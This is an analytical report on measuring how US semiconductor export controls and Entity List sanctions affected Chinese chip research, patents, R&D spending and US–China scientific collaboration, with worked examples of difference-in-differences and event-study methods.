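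The lag between the controls and their effect on publications includes the time for writing, peer review, and usually revision, and the wait for a journal slot, as well as the research itself. The Emerging Technology Observatory files papers by publication date, so a 2023 paper may describe measurements from 2021. Harm could show up sooner than any benefit, because a team that lost a supplier halfway through a project might have dropped a paper due in 2023, while new funding has to pay for a whole project before it leads to a paper.

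Trade responds to export controls much faster than research output does. *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024) used monthly trade figures up to September 2023 and found that US exports of processors and chip-making equipment to China fell significantly after the October 2022 rules, so the controls reduced some supplies within a year.

The Observatory's newer release adds 2024, but analysts cannot join its much lower counts to the earlier ones. The Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that removing Web of Science data cut only about 7% of publications, fairly evenly across regions and fields. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* also mentions more accurate data on authors' employers and a larger set of research fields. Better employer data would move papers between countries without changing the world total, which fell by about 80%.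 The new classification of fields is therefore the most likely cause of the drop.

### Four ways to estimate the counterfactual

An **interrupted time series** uses only China's own past. The researcher fits a line to output before the policy, extends it, and measures how far later output departs from it:

papers in year t = a + b × t + c × Post + d × (t − T) × Post

T is the year of the policy, and Post is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. The existing trend is a + b × t, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the yearly growth.

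This method's weakness is that c and d also include the effects of anything else that happened around year T. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes after 2022 in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Asian output in the health and life sciences seemed to leap in 2023, but the paper concluded that 2022 had been unusually low, probably because of the pandemic, and that the line from 2021 to 2024 was almost straight. A study of chip papers with a break in late 2022 could mistake a similar rebound for an effect of the controls.

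**Difference-in-differences** adds a comparison group that the policy did not affect. It works like the calculation of China's extra shift towards a topic, but with output in place of shares:

effect = (China after − China before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Researchers usually estimate this with a regression. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) applies one to individual scientists' funding and changes of topic:

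outcome = β × (Treat × Post) + a constant for each scientist + a constant for each year + controls

Treat is 1 for scientists exposed to US–China tensions and 0 for the others, and Post is 1 from 2019 onward and 0 before. The constant for each scientist accounts for lasting differences between people, and the constant for each year accounts for changes that affected everyone. β is the extra change among the exposed scientists compared with the others.

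The result depends heavily on the comparison group. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Papers per year (invented) | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip papers | 20,000 | 28,000 | +40% |
| Chinese papers in an unaffected field | 10,000 | 15,000 | +50% |
| Chip papers from other countries | 40,000 | 42,000 | +5% |
| Other countries' papers in the unaffected field | 50,000 | 55,000 | +10% |

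The estimated effect of the controls depends on how Chinese chip research would have grown without them. If it had grown like chip research elsewhere, it would have reached 21,000 papers, so the controls added 7,000 to the actual total of 28,000. If it had grown like the other Chinese field, it would have reached 30,000, so the controls reduced the total by 2,000.

The result also depends on whether growth is measured in papers or percentages. Chinese chip research grew by 8,000 papers and the other Chinese field by 5,000, so the second comparison gives a gain of 3,000 papers, but a loss in percentage terms. Percentages are usually the better choice for groups of very different sizes.

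A **triple difference** uses both comparisons. In the example, chip research outside China grew 5 percentage points more slowly than the unaffected field. The researcher therefore assumes that, without the controls, Chinese chip research would also have grown 5 points more slowly than the other Chinese field, or by 45%, to 29,000 papers. The estimated effect is a loss of 1,000 papers.

Real figures vary just as widely. China's chip papers grew 41% between 2018 and 2023, which was 58 percentage points more than the American figure that Pandey reports, 35 more than South Korea's and only 15 more than India's. But Chinese research as a whole may have grown faster than Chinese chip research. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) counts 604,000 Chinese publications across all fields in the Scopus database in 2018 and 1.31 million in 2025. (Wagner calls this a 54% increase, but the totals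 imply 117%.) At a steady growth rate, the total would have risen about 74% by 2023, 33 points more than chip papers.

These gaps show that an analyst who compares China only with other countries will tend to find that the controls spurred research, while one who compares chip research with the rest of Chinese science may find that they held it back. The gaps do not measure the controls' effect, because nearly all the years they cover came before the October 2022 rules and the two databases differ.

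An **event study** estimates the gap between China and the comparison group separately for each year or quarter, usually setting the gap in the last period before the policy to zero. If the earlier gaps are also close to zero, the two groups were moving together before the policy, which makes the comparison more believable. Because of publication lag, a response to the October 2022 rules should build up slowly from about 2024, so a jump in January 2023 would probably have another cause.

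### Where the assumptions are likely to fail

Difference-in-differences assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Chip research in China and the United States clearly did not follow parallel trends. The National Science Board's counts imply that growth in Chinese semiconductor papers averaged about 15% a year between 2002 and 2023, while American papers grew by less than 2% a year up to their 2018 peak. A simple comparison of the two countries would therefore attribute to the controls a gap that had been widening since long before they began.

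Researchers can allow each country its own trend and test whether the gap widened faster after the controls. This requires many years of data from before the controls and assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. But rapid growth usually slows as a field gets larger. If Chinese growth was going to slow anyway, extending the earlier trend overestimates what output would have been without the controls, and researchers could mistake the slowdown for damage from the controls.

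After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, Chinese laboratories and officials had good reason to expect wider restrictions. If they began to stockpile equipment or fund substitutes then, part of the response to the 2022 controls came before the controls themselves, and a study that treats 2019 to 2022 as the "before" period will miss it. In an event study, such an early response looks much like a pre-existing difference in trends.

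Starting the "after" period in 2019 also makes it hard to separate the effect of the Huawei listing from that of the Justice Department's China Initiative when the data are yearly. The initiative began in November 2018, only six months before the listing, and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy* uses 2019 as its first year after the initiative began.

Spillovers occur when a policy also changes the comparison group. Suppose the controls lead Chinese researchers to write 1,000 chip papers instead of 1,000 physics papers. Comparing the two fields would then show an effect of 2,000, although chip papers rose by only 1,000. A field close to chips, such as photonics, is the most likely to have had a similar trend, but also the most likely to gain or lose researchers because of the controls.

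Comparisons between countries can also be distorted by spillovers, because the controls can affect output in both. If the controls prevent a paper by Chinese and American coauthors, each country's total falls by one under full counting. The difference between the totals does not change, so the estimate omits the loss.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses a triple difference to estimate the effect of US technology restrictions on patenting. Chinese applications at the US patent office fell by 9% to 40% relative to those at the European Patent Office and the World Intellectual Property Organization. But the study also suggests that the shrinking US market discouraged Chinese companies from filing anywhere abroad. If so, applications at the comparison offices also fell, and the true effect was larger than the estimate.

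Citations are even harder to compare. Stahlschmidt and Hinze had to remove the Chinese papers from their data because China's growth had affected every country's citation scores. Anyone studying the controls' effect on citations would face much the same problem.

Several other events happened within a few months of the October 2022 rules. That summer, Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip manufacturing and research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and China abandoned most of its pandemic restrictions on 7 December. Yearly paper counts cannot separate the effects of events only weeks apart, so a study has to rely on its comparison groups to cancel out the other events.

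| Other change | Cancelled by comparing with another Chinese field? | Cancelled by comparing with chip papers elsewhere? | Cancelled by a triple difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions in China | Yes, if they disrupted both fields equally | No | Yes, on the same condition |
| China's 2020 reform of how universities judge researchers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worldwide growth in demand for AI chips | No | Yes | Yes |
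| New Chinese chip schools and chip funding | No | No | No |

The problem in the last row is the most serious. Tsinghua University opened a School of Integrated Circuits in April 2021, and other leading universities did the same. These schools affect chip research in China and little else, so none of the comparisons removes their effect. Researchers could adjust for the number of new posts or grants, but if Beijing created some of them because of the Huawei restrictions, the adjustment would also remove part of the controls' effect. To decide how much to adjust, researchers would need to know why each programme began, which paper counts don't show.

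Researchers may also have changed how they describe the same work. Wagner compared samples of computer science papers from before and after 2018. "Cryptography" became 63% less frequent in titles and abstracts from China but only 6% less frequent worldwide. The frequency of words for civilian uses, such as agriculture, rose much faster in the Chinese papers. Wagner suggests that researchers were avoiding sensitive language, though the samples were small and the results are preliminary. If chip researchers do the same, software that identifies chip papers by their abstracts will miss more Chinese work after the controls than before.

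### AI-assisted writing

Language models have made papers faster to write, which raises recent paper counts for reasons unrelated to export controls. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv, the main server for unreviewed papers in physics and computer science, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026.

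Submissions to arXiv grew by about 10% a year for eight years and then by 40% a year for two. At the earlier pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, about 15,600 fewer than it did. Boboris attributes part of the recent increase to AI tools. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a stopgap, so later counts of preprints will partly reflect the cap.

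AI seems to have raised research output more for some groups than for others, so a comparison group may not fully cancel the increase. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) links the use of these models to 36.2% more papers per author on arXiv, and to 43.0% more for authors whose names and institutions suggest they are not native English speakers.

Suppose that 70% of Chinese chip researchers and 50% of American ones write with AI (these rates are invented), and that it raises the output of those who use it by 43% in China and 36% in the United States. Total output would then rise by 30% in China and 18% in the United States. A comparison of the two countries would show Chinese output growing by 12 percentage points more, even if the controls had no effect.

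The true gap may be much smaller, because productive researchers may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) confirms that AI use differs between countries, but finds that the researchers whose use grew most published only slightly more papers than before. Bekkerman and colleagues found that most trends in scientific writing and collaboration continued unbroken after 2022, but growth in the number of computer science and physics papers seemed to speed up. Their data end in 2025 and so exclude part of the surge at arXiv.

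Growth also differs by field. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, notes that submissions in arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over two years, while total submissions doubled. A study that compared Chinese chip papers with Chinese AI papers could therefore mistake the rapid growth in AI papers for severe damage to chip research from the controls. Papers that report measurements on a working chip are probably less affected by this kind of growth, because writing is a small part of the work.

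Some of the additional papers may contain good research that AI made possible. They would still distort an estimate of the controls' effect, because their authors would have written them even without the controls. The distortion is small for counts that end in 2023 but much larger from 2024 to 2026, when the effects of the October 2022 rules should begin to appear in publications.

### An event study of China's open AI projects

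*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses an event study based on the dates of US policies to examine whether chip restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards AI models that anyone can download and modify. Its main outcome is "forks" on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Forking a project creates a personal copy to work on and takes seconds, so there is no publication lag.

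The study counted weekly forks in the five weeks around each of four dates: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022 and the export controls of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. The CHIPS Act is not an export control, but the study reports that the response was strongest around the controls. Its triple difference compared China with the United States, and projects involving large language models with other projects.

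After the four dates, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the China series and by 0.012 in the US series. The difference, 0.131, is about one additional fork per project every eight weeks.

Jin and colleagues did not know where the programmers were, so they assigned every GitHub fork made through hour 17 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time. If Jin and colleagues did too, the Chinese series would run from 8 a.m. to 2 a.m. in Beijing, but it would also include the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. The American series would cover only the remaining six hours, when most of China is asleep.

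The "Chinese" series therefore covers three times as many hours. If forks were spread evenly over the day, a worldwide rise in interest would add three times as many forks to the "Chinese" series as to the "American" one. The reported difference was twelvefold, so the extra hours alone probably do not explain it, but some of the "Chinese" response may have come from other countries.

The timing of the controls also makes their effect harder to isolate. If the weeks run from the day of each event, the baseline week for the October 2022 controls was 30 September to 6 October. Nearly all of that week fell within China's National Day holiday, so Chinese activity would have risen the following week even without the controls. The comparison with other projects removes this rise only if the holiday affected both kinds of project equally. The window after the December 2024 controls includes 26 December,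 when DeepSeek released its V3 model and gave programmers everywhere a new reason to copy Chinese code.

Jin and colleagues also studied papers, though on AI and not on chips. They counted work on ways to save computing power, such as compressing models, and found that China's numbers rose relative to America's after the third quarter of 2022. The data begin in January 2022, which leaves only two earlier quarters, too few to establish a trend. (One caption gives the third quarter of 2020 as the baseline, but the data do not go back that far.)

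The study measured the difference between the two countries in absolute numbers instead of percentages, so the gap would widen even if both grew at the same rate. If China went from 400 to 800 and the United States from 300 to 600, the gap would double from 100 to 200. The study also counted each author of a paper separately, so larger teams would raise the Chinese count without any additional papers. Bekkerman and colleagues found that teams on Asian computer science papers grew faster after 2022.

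The fork results are reasonable evidence that interest in open AI models rose around the times of the controls. Jin and colleagues describe the link as an association. The paper results give little reason to think the controls caused the shift in research topics.

### No comparable study of chip papers

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied difference-in-differences, an event study or a triple difference to counts of chip papers. Economists have used these methods to study other effects of the controls, such as those on the finances of listed companies (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, 2026). Wagner's study covers Chinese papers but, as Wagner states, has no method for attributing changes to a policy.

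The closest study of Chinese papers concerns the China Initiative. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6%. Both groups experienced the same pandemic and changes in Chinese science policy, so the comparison largely removes the effects of those events.

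A similar comparison within Chinese chip research could account for new schools and funding, which other comparisons do not. Researchers could compare teams that had chips made at advanced foreign fabs before 2019 with teams that had always used older Chinese fabs. Both groups could benefit from a new school or grant programme, but the controls mainly threatened the first group's supply. The comparison would show how much losing foreign manufacturing hurt the teams that relied on it. It could not show whether the controls increased Chinese chip research overall, because any additional money from Beijing that reached both groups equally would also cancel out.

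## What sanctions did to Chinese companies' research and patents

Nobody has isolated the controls' effect on chip papers, but economists have estimated how US restrictions affected Chinese companies' research spending and patents, with conflicting results. Researchers at the World Bank found that companies filed fewer patents after the United States put them on the Entity List, while researchers in Shanghai and Bangkok found that sanctioned companies filed many more. A study of an older US rule found that Chinese importers did more research once they lost access to American products.

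### Patents and research budgets as measures

Companies contribute to few chip papers, so paper counts measure little of their research. Patents cover more of it. A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for disclosing how it works. A company has to apply before it makes the invention public, because patent offices reject anything that is already known. Applications also name the inventors, so researchers can see who worked together.

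Patents are an imperfect record of research. Companies keep some inventions secret, particularly manufacturing methods that a rival could not work out from the finished product. They also patent minor ideas to block competitors or, in China, to collect local government subsidies. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, note that China's telecommunications-equipment and computer makers were especially prone to such strategic filing during the patent boom of 2007 to 2011.

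A simple count gives every patent the same weight. But China grants an invention patent only after an examiner checks that the idea is new and inventive, while it registers utility models, which cover smaller improvements, after much lighter checks. Companies also seek protection for the same invention in several countries, so adding totals from different patent offices counts it more than once.

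*Technological Decoupling?*, the World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), leaves out utility models and counts each invention once, at its earliest filing. To adjust for quality, it divides the citations a patent receives within three years by the average for similar patents, much as field-weighted citation impact does for papers.

Spending on research and development (R&D) responds faster than patents, since a company can change its budget within months, but it measures effort rather than results. Researchers often divide it by a company's assets or revenue to get "R&D intensity", which can rise just because the company has shrunk. For example, a company with assets of 1,000 million yuan that spends 50 million on R&D has an intensity of 5%. If its assets fall to 850 million and its R&D spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.9%.

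### The 2007 "China rule"

In June 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. An American exporter needed a licence if it knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put the product to military use. Many exporters could not work out their customers' links to the Chinese military, so they avoided such sales altogether.

In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the way BIS drew up its list. The July 2006 draft covered 77 product groups, each with its own six-digit customs code. After public comments and a review by several agencies, BIS dropped 18 groups and restricted the other 59. The reviewers considered a product's military usefulness first, then how much of it the United States exported, and then whether other countries could supply it.

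Liu and colleagues compared companies that had imported at least one restricted product before 2007 with companies that had imported a dropped product but no restricted one. The second group resembles the affected companies more closely than Chinese manufacturers in general do, because it had also depended on foreign technology that Washington considered sensitive. The data cover about 10,400 large manufacturers from 2000 to 2013, excluding 2010.

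| What the company did in a given year | Share of companies before 2007 | Change in share, in percentage points | Change in value or number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported restricted products from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imported restricted products from any country | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Spent money on R&D | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Applied for any patent | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Applied for a patent related to restricted products | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
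| Applied for any other patent | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |

Suppliers in other countries did not make up for the lost American imports. The affected companies did more research, and much of it was unrelated to replacing the restricted products. The number of inventors named on their patents rose by 30.4%. Their sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% over the same period, so overall growth does not explain the additional research.

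The increase in patenting lasted for at least six years. Private companies accounted for most of it, though the sample had too few state-owned companies to conclude much about them. The main count includes utility models, but the number of invention patents that examiners later granted also rose. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the companies were not just copying foreign technology.

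**Domestic suppliers** also responded. Using tax invoices, Liu and colleagues identified 1,321 Chinese manufacturers that sold to the affected companies and worked in industries that made restricted products. They compared these with 677 similar suppliers of dropped products. The share of suppliers applying for a related patent each year rose by 4.4 percentage points, from about 2%, and the number of such patents rose by 361%. Suppliers' R&D spending and other patents did not change significantly.

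The 361% increase is from a very low base. The average supplier had filed about 0.02 related patents a year, and the rule added about 0.07. Across all 1,321 suppliers, that is roughly 95 more patents a year.

The supplier result also has a serious weakness. The invoices begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues assumed that companies doing business together then had also done so before 2007. Some suppliers may have won these customers later because they had developed a substitute for an American product. The comparison would then count successful innovators as affected suppliers and exaggerate the rule's effect.

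The results for importers are more reliable, though some depend on the method used. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company to a very similar one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending did not. With another method and a smaller sample, the increase in patents related to restricted products remained significant, but the increase in all patents did not.

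Differences between industries may account for part of the increase. The restricted products were mostly electrical equipment and machinery, while the dropped ones were mostly machinery and optical or surgical instruments. China's 2006 push for "indigenous innovation" came a year before the rule. If that policy helped electronics more than other industries, the estimated effect of the rule would include some of the policy's effect, because the main regression controls for year-to-year changes in each county but not in each industry.

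Semiconductors were among the restricted products, but Liu and colleagues give no separate estimate for chip companies. Their percentages may not apply to the 2022 controls, because an imported component is much easier to replace than an advanced lithography machine, and Japan and the Netherlands have also restricted equipment since 2023.

### Patents after a company joins the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted products, whereas the Entity List restricts named buyers. Cao and colleagues used a world patent database to study about 28,000 Chinese companies that filed patents in at least three years between 2006 and 2021. They identified 182 of these companies as sanctioned. For their main estimate, they compared each company added to the list from 2013 to 2019 with an unsanctioned company in the same sector that had a similar patent history.

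Sanctioned companies filed 9.9% fewer patents than they otherwise would have. Adjusted for citations, the fall was 14.0%, which implies that the average patent was also cited about 5% less. Patents filed with the US or European office or through the World Intellectual Property Organization fell by about 16%. The estimated fall in all patents was about 24% with a different method, designed for companies that join the list in different years, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

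The average combines opposite results for two groups of companies. Sanctioned companies that had previously worked with inventors in the United States filed about 19% fewer patents, while those without such ties filed about 56% more. The increase came mainly from companies that filed in years when they would otherwise have filed nothing. Cao and colleagues also found that sanctioned companies named fewer US inventors on each patent, which supports their explanation that the loss of American partners caused the decline.

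Companies with strong research of their own were less affected. Among the 10% of companies with the largest patent stocks in their industry, total patenting hardly changed after the listing, though patent applications abroad still fell by about 8%.

The study may understate the effect of sanctions because it defines a sanctioned company broadly. When the United States listed one part of a corporate group, Cao and colleagues generally treated the group's other companies as sanctioned too. Listings do not automatically cover subsidiaries, so some of these companies may have lost nothing.

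The Justice Department's China Initiative, which overlapped with many of the listings, may also have discouraged American inventors from working with these companies, and that could have had the opposite effect on the estimate. Cao and colleagues allow for changes that affected a whole sector equally, but the initiative could have hurt companies with American partners more than others in their sector.

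Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, reached the opposite conclusion. They studied companies traded on mainland China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and found that companies applied for more patents after being added to the Entity List. They estimated an increase of 0.66 in the natural logarithm of patents plus one, which they read as a 66% rise. An increase of 0.66 in the logarithm is actually a rise of about 94%.

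The study covers only 30 sanctioned companies, a small sample to support such a large effect. They came from 16 industries, including integrated circuits, while the comparison group drew on all 225 industries outside finance. Before they were added to the list, the sanctioned companies filed roughly three times as many patents as the comparison companies.

Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences such as size, age and debt but did not match companies by industry or patent history. If Chinese technology companies were increasing their patenting faster than, say, road builders or retailers, the estimated effect of the Entity List would include that difference. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly beforehand, but a test with 30 companies could easily miss a difference.

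Only about half of the applications in Zhang and colleagues' sample were for invention patents. They checked these separately, but their main estimate covers all types, so part of the increase may consist of minor inventions. The rise also began in the year of the listing. New research rarely produces a patent application so quickly, so the first applications were probably for work the companies had already done.

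### Research spending after a listing

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that R&D intensity at publicly traded manufacturers rose by 16.58% in the year after a listing. They attribute the rise to government subsidies, changes in companies' inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. The increase was larger at state-owned companies and at those that Chinese industrial policy supported. But the additional spending had a small or negative effect on the companies' innovation output.

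R&D intensity would also rise by 16.58% if R&D spending stayed the same and the company shrank by about 14%. Hayakawa and Yang tested this with data on manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022, matching sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones. After a listing, total assets fell but R&D spending did not change significantly. They concluded that the higher intensity in earlier studies may come from shrinking assets rather than more research.

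Estimates of how much sanctioned companies shrink make this explanation plausible. Albertson and colleagues studied 149 sanctioned companies, publicly traded and privately owned, using data from 2012 to 2024. Over the five years after a company was sanctioned, its revenue was on average 58% lower than it would have been without sanctions, and its total assets were 36% lower. Zhang and colleagues' finding that R&D rose has the same problem, because they measured R&D spending as a share of revenue, which can rise just because revenue falls.

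Hayakawa and Yang's estimate of the listings' effect on research budgets is not statistically significant, but the listings may still have caused a moderate rise or fall. And a company that keeps its research budget steady while its business shrinks has still chosen to protect research over other spending.

The response also depended on how strictly US officials reviewed licence applications. Companies whose applications were considered case by case built up inventories, probably because they expected tighter rules later. Companies that faced a stricter presumption of denial received more government subsidies, as the funding explanation for China's research growth predicts, but their R&D spending did not measurably increase. Some of the subsidies may have replaced money the companies would have spent themselves.

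Huawei is the best-known example of a sanctioned company that spent more on research. According to Hayakawa and Yang, its R&D budget rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, the year before the US added it to the Entity List, and to 161.5 billion in 2022. Growth slowed from about 19% a year before the listing to about 12% a year afterwards. The budget might have grown more without the restrictions, since Huawei lost much of its phone business because of them. Studies of publicly traded companies leave out Huawei, the most important case, because it is privately held.

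### Suppliers, competitors and sister companies

Sanctions on one company can also change how much research others do. Cao and colleagues identified 40 technology fields, many in electronic communication and measurement, in which sanctioned companies were leading Chinese innovators. Unsanctioned Chinese companies in these fields, including the sanctioned companies' competitors, filed about 7% fewer patents after the listings. The fall was again concentrated among companies that had worked with US inventors. On average, therefore, competitors did not make up for the sanctioned companies' lost patents.

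The effect on other fields depended on whether they used the sanctioned technology or contributed to it. Cao and colleagues measured these links with patent citations. Companies filed about 5% fewer patents in a field if a tenth of its citations went to sanctioned fields, and about 5% more if a tenth of the citations it received came from them. (These results follow the paper's introduction and table of estimates; its conclusion reverses them.) Neither estimate was statistically significant for high-technology patents alone, but in a simpler comparison, companies filed about 2% fewer of these patents in fields that drew on sanctioned technology more than they contributed to it.

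The increase among contributing fields resembles Liu and colleagues' result for suppliers in 2007. In both cases, companies that could help replace American technology patented more. This pattern is some of the better evidence that export controls can create demand for Chinese research, though citations between fields show only that one technology builds on another, not that the companies trade with each other.

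A corporate group may also move research from a sanctioned company to a subsidiary that can still buy American equipment. Albertson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and Lyu, which found more innovation at companies whose sister companies were on the Entity List. When research moves this way, a study of only the sanctioned company would show a decline even if the group as a whole did as much research as before.

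### Patents filed between the United States and China

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, measured how often American inventors applied for patents in China and Chinese inventors applied in the United States. They used monthly applications in about 39,000 narrow technology fields from 2015 to 2020. After January 2018, American applications in China fell by about 5% overall, while Chinese applications in the United States hardly changed.

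Yang and colleagues then used machine learning to sort the fields into three groups by how patent applications had changed. American applications in China fell sharply in 12% of the fields, and Chinese applications in the United States fell sharply in 9%. They estimated that applications in these fields fell by about 35% and 30%, respectively, relative to other fields and other countries (reported as log changes of about 0.44 and 0.36).

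Yang and colleagues classified a field as affected by US policy if its applications had fallen, and then measured how much they had fallen, so part of the decline they found results from how they chose the fields. If applications in every field had moved at random, the same sorting would still have produced one group with a decline and another with an increase. In one group of fields, applications did rise by more than half in both directions. They compared their result with randomly chosen sets of fields, but they had not selected those sets for falling applications, so the test does not address the problem.

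The study is also a poor guide to the effects of the chip controls. January 2018 is when the United States imposed its first tariffs of the trade war, 16 months before it added Huawei to the Entity List. The most affected industries included bioenergy, electric vehicle equipment and digital media, as well as information networks.

### Why the results conflict

The percentages in the table are estimated effects, not simple changes over time.

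| Study | Years of data | Measure | Result | Coverage of chip companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2000–2013 | Patents filed in China | +41.3% | Manufacturers at large; semiconductors among the restricted products |
| Cao and colleagues | 2006–2021 | Patents, each invention counted once | −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for citations | All industries together |
| Hu and colleagues | 2013–2022 | R&D intensity | +16.58% | Manufacturers at large |
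| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | R&D spending | No significant change | Manufacturing and information technology |
| Yang and colleagues | 2015–2020 | Patents filed between the US and China | Little change overall | All technologies together |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2017–2022 | Patents of all types | About +94% | Integrated circuits among 16 sanctioned industries |

Some of these results are compatible. A company can spend more on research and patent less if its engineers are redesigning existing products to work without American parts, which is expensive but may produce nothing new enough to patent. Hu and colleagues found higher R&D intensity and flat or falling output, which fits this explanation but also the simpler one that the companies shrank.

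A company that wants to show officials it is becoming self-reliant can also file more patents on smaller ideas. This would raise Zhang and colleagues' count but might not raise one adjusted for citations. Cao and colleagues found that both quantity and quality fell, so quality alone does not explain why the two studies disagree.

The choice of patent office does not explain the 9.9% fall in total patents either. A sanctioned company that expects to lose its American customers has less reason to pay for American patents, even if its research does not fall, and this probably accounts for part of the 16% fall in international patents. But the total counts each invention only once, and before 2018 about 98% of the sanctioned companies' inventions in Cao and colleagues' data included an application in China, so the 9.9% fall must consist mainly of inventions that would have had a Chinese application.

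A more likely explanation is that the two studies cover different companies. Cao and colleagues estimate that patenting fell at companies with earlier US co-inventors and rose at those without them. By those estimates, the average effect would be positive in any sample where fewer than about two-thirds of the sanctioned companies had earlier US co-inventors. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their 30 companies had them. Publicly traded companies can also raise money from investors, which may help them keep up their research after being sanctioned.

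The 2007 study found larger gains than the World Bank study partly because it covered a longer period. Liu and colleagues followed companies for six years, long enough for them to develop substitutes. Many of the companies in the World Bank study were added to the Entity List in 2018 or 2019, so the data on them cover at most two or three years after listing. Albertson and colleagues found that the value of sanctioned companies' intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell at first and began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest that new patents may explain the recovery, but they did not measure patents.

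However, timing cannot explain why the two Entity List studies of patents disagree. Two years after a listing, Zhang and colleagues found that the increase in patents was still growing, while Cao and colleagues found a clear fall in high-technology patents. Cao and colleagues' World Bank estimate deserves more weight because it compares sanctioned companies with similar ones and excludes utility models. It is good evidence that the Entity List reduced the average sanctioned company's patenting in the short term, but it does not rule out a later recovery.

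None of these studies gives a separate estimate of research spending or patents for chip companies. The closest results come from Albertson and colleagues, who found that revenue fell faster after a listing in the electronics and computer industries than in other industries. Costs also rose significantly at electronics companies. Lower revenue and higher costs leave less money for research, but subsidies could make up the difference.

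The studies also provide little evidence about the October 2022 rules. Liu and colleagues' data end nine years before those rules, and the others' data on research and patents end in 2022 or earlier. Researchers would find it hard to extend the same comparisons to later years, because the rules applied to the whole country. An unsanctioned Chinese chip company was a reasonable comparison for a sanctioned one in 2019, but by 2023 it had also lost access to many of the same advanced chips and tools.

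## What happened to listed universities and to joint research

The Entity List also names Chinese universities, which produce far more of the country's chip papers than its companies do. Researchers at listed universities may still publish with American colleagues, but they can lose access to equipment, and some of those colleagues may stop working with them. The decline in collaboration is easier to study than the loss of equipment because papers list their authors' affiliations.

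### The Seven Sons of National Defence

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are seven Chinese universities with close ties to the military: Beihang University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, the Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven were on the Entity List by the end of 2020.

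Lu and Xiao, in *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration*, examined 361,573 papers by researchers at these universities. The number of papers written with American institutions grew from 2007 to 2019 and then declined, whether the Chinese or the American side led the work. Papers with other Chinese institutions rose sharply in 2022 and peaked in 2023. Papers with partners in other countries, such as France and Russia, kept increasing until 2023.

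Lu and Xiao conclude that the sanctions pushed the universities towards other partners and reduced the output of the Chinese researchers and their close American collaborators. The evidence for lower output is thin, because the study counts joint papers and not each researcher's total publications, and the seven universities' combined output kept growing through the pandemic. Lu and Xiao describe their findings as preliminary. They do not state the size of the decline and have not yet estimated how much of it the sanctions caused.

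One of the study's totals also looks wrong. If it were right, 82% of the papers led by the seven universities (203,112 of 249,151) would have had American partners, yet 77% of all Chinese papers in 2018 had no foreign co-author, according to Wagner. The decline the study reports is more believable than its counts, because other sources show the same decline for China as a whole.

That national decline makes it hard to blame the Entity List for what happened at these seven universities. Doing so convincingly would require evidence that they lost more American partners than similar unlisted universities did, and Lu and Xiao don't make that comparison. The United States also added several of the seven to the list only in 2020. Joint projects usually take at least a year to publish, so a decline that began that year probably had other causes. One that Lu and Xiao mention is that the United States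 refused visas to a growing number of students and staff from these universities.

### The wider decline in joint research

The share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author peaked at 26.6% in 2018 and had fallen by about 7 percentage points by 2023, according to an analysis of the InCites database reported in Scientific American. Most of the decline was in papers with American co-authors, whose share had peaked in 2017.

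Joint research also declined in technologies that governments consider sensitive. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* covers more than seven million papers on 74 critical technologies. In 2016 nearly half of China's international collaborations involved American scientists, but the share has since dropped to just over a quarter. China has worked more with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran, though the United States is still its largest partner.

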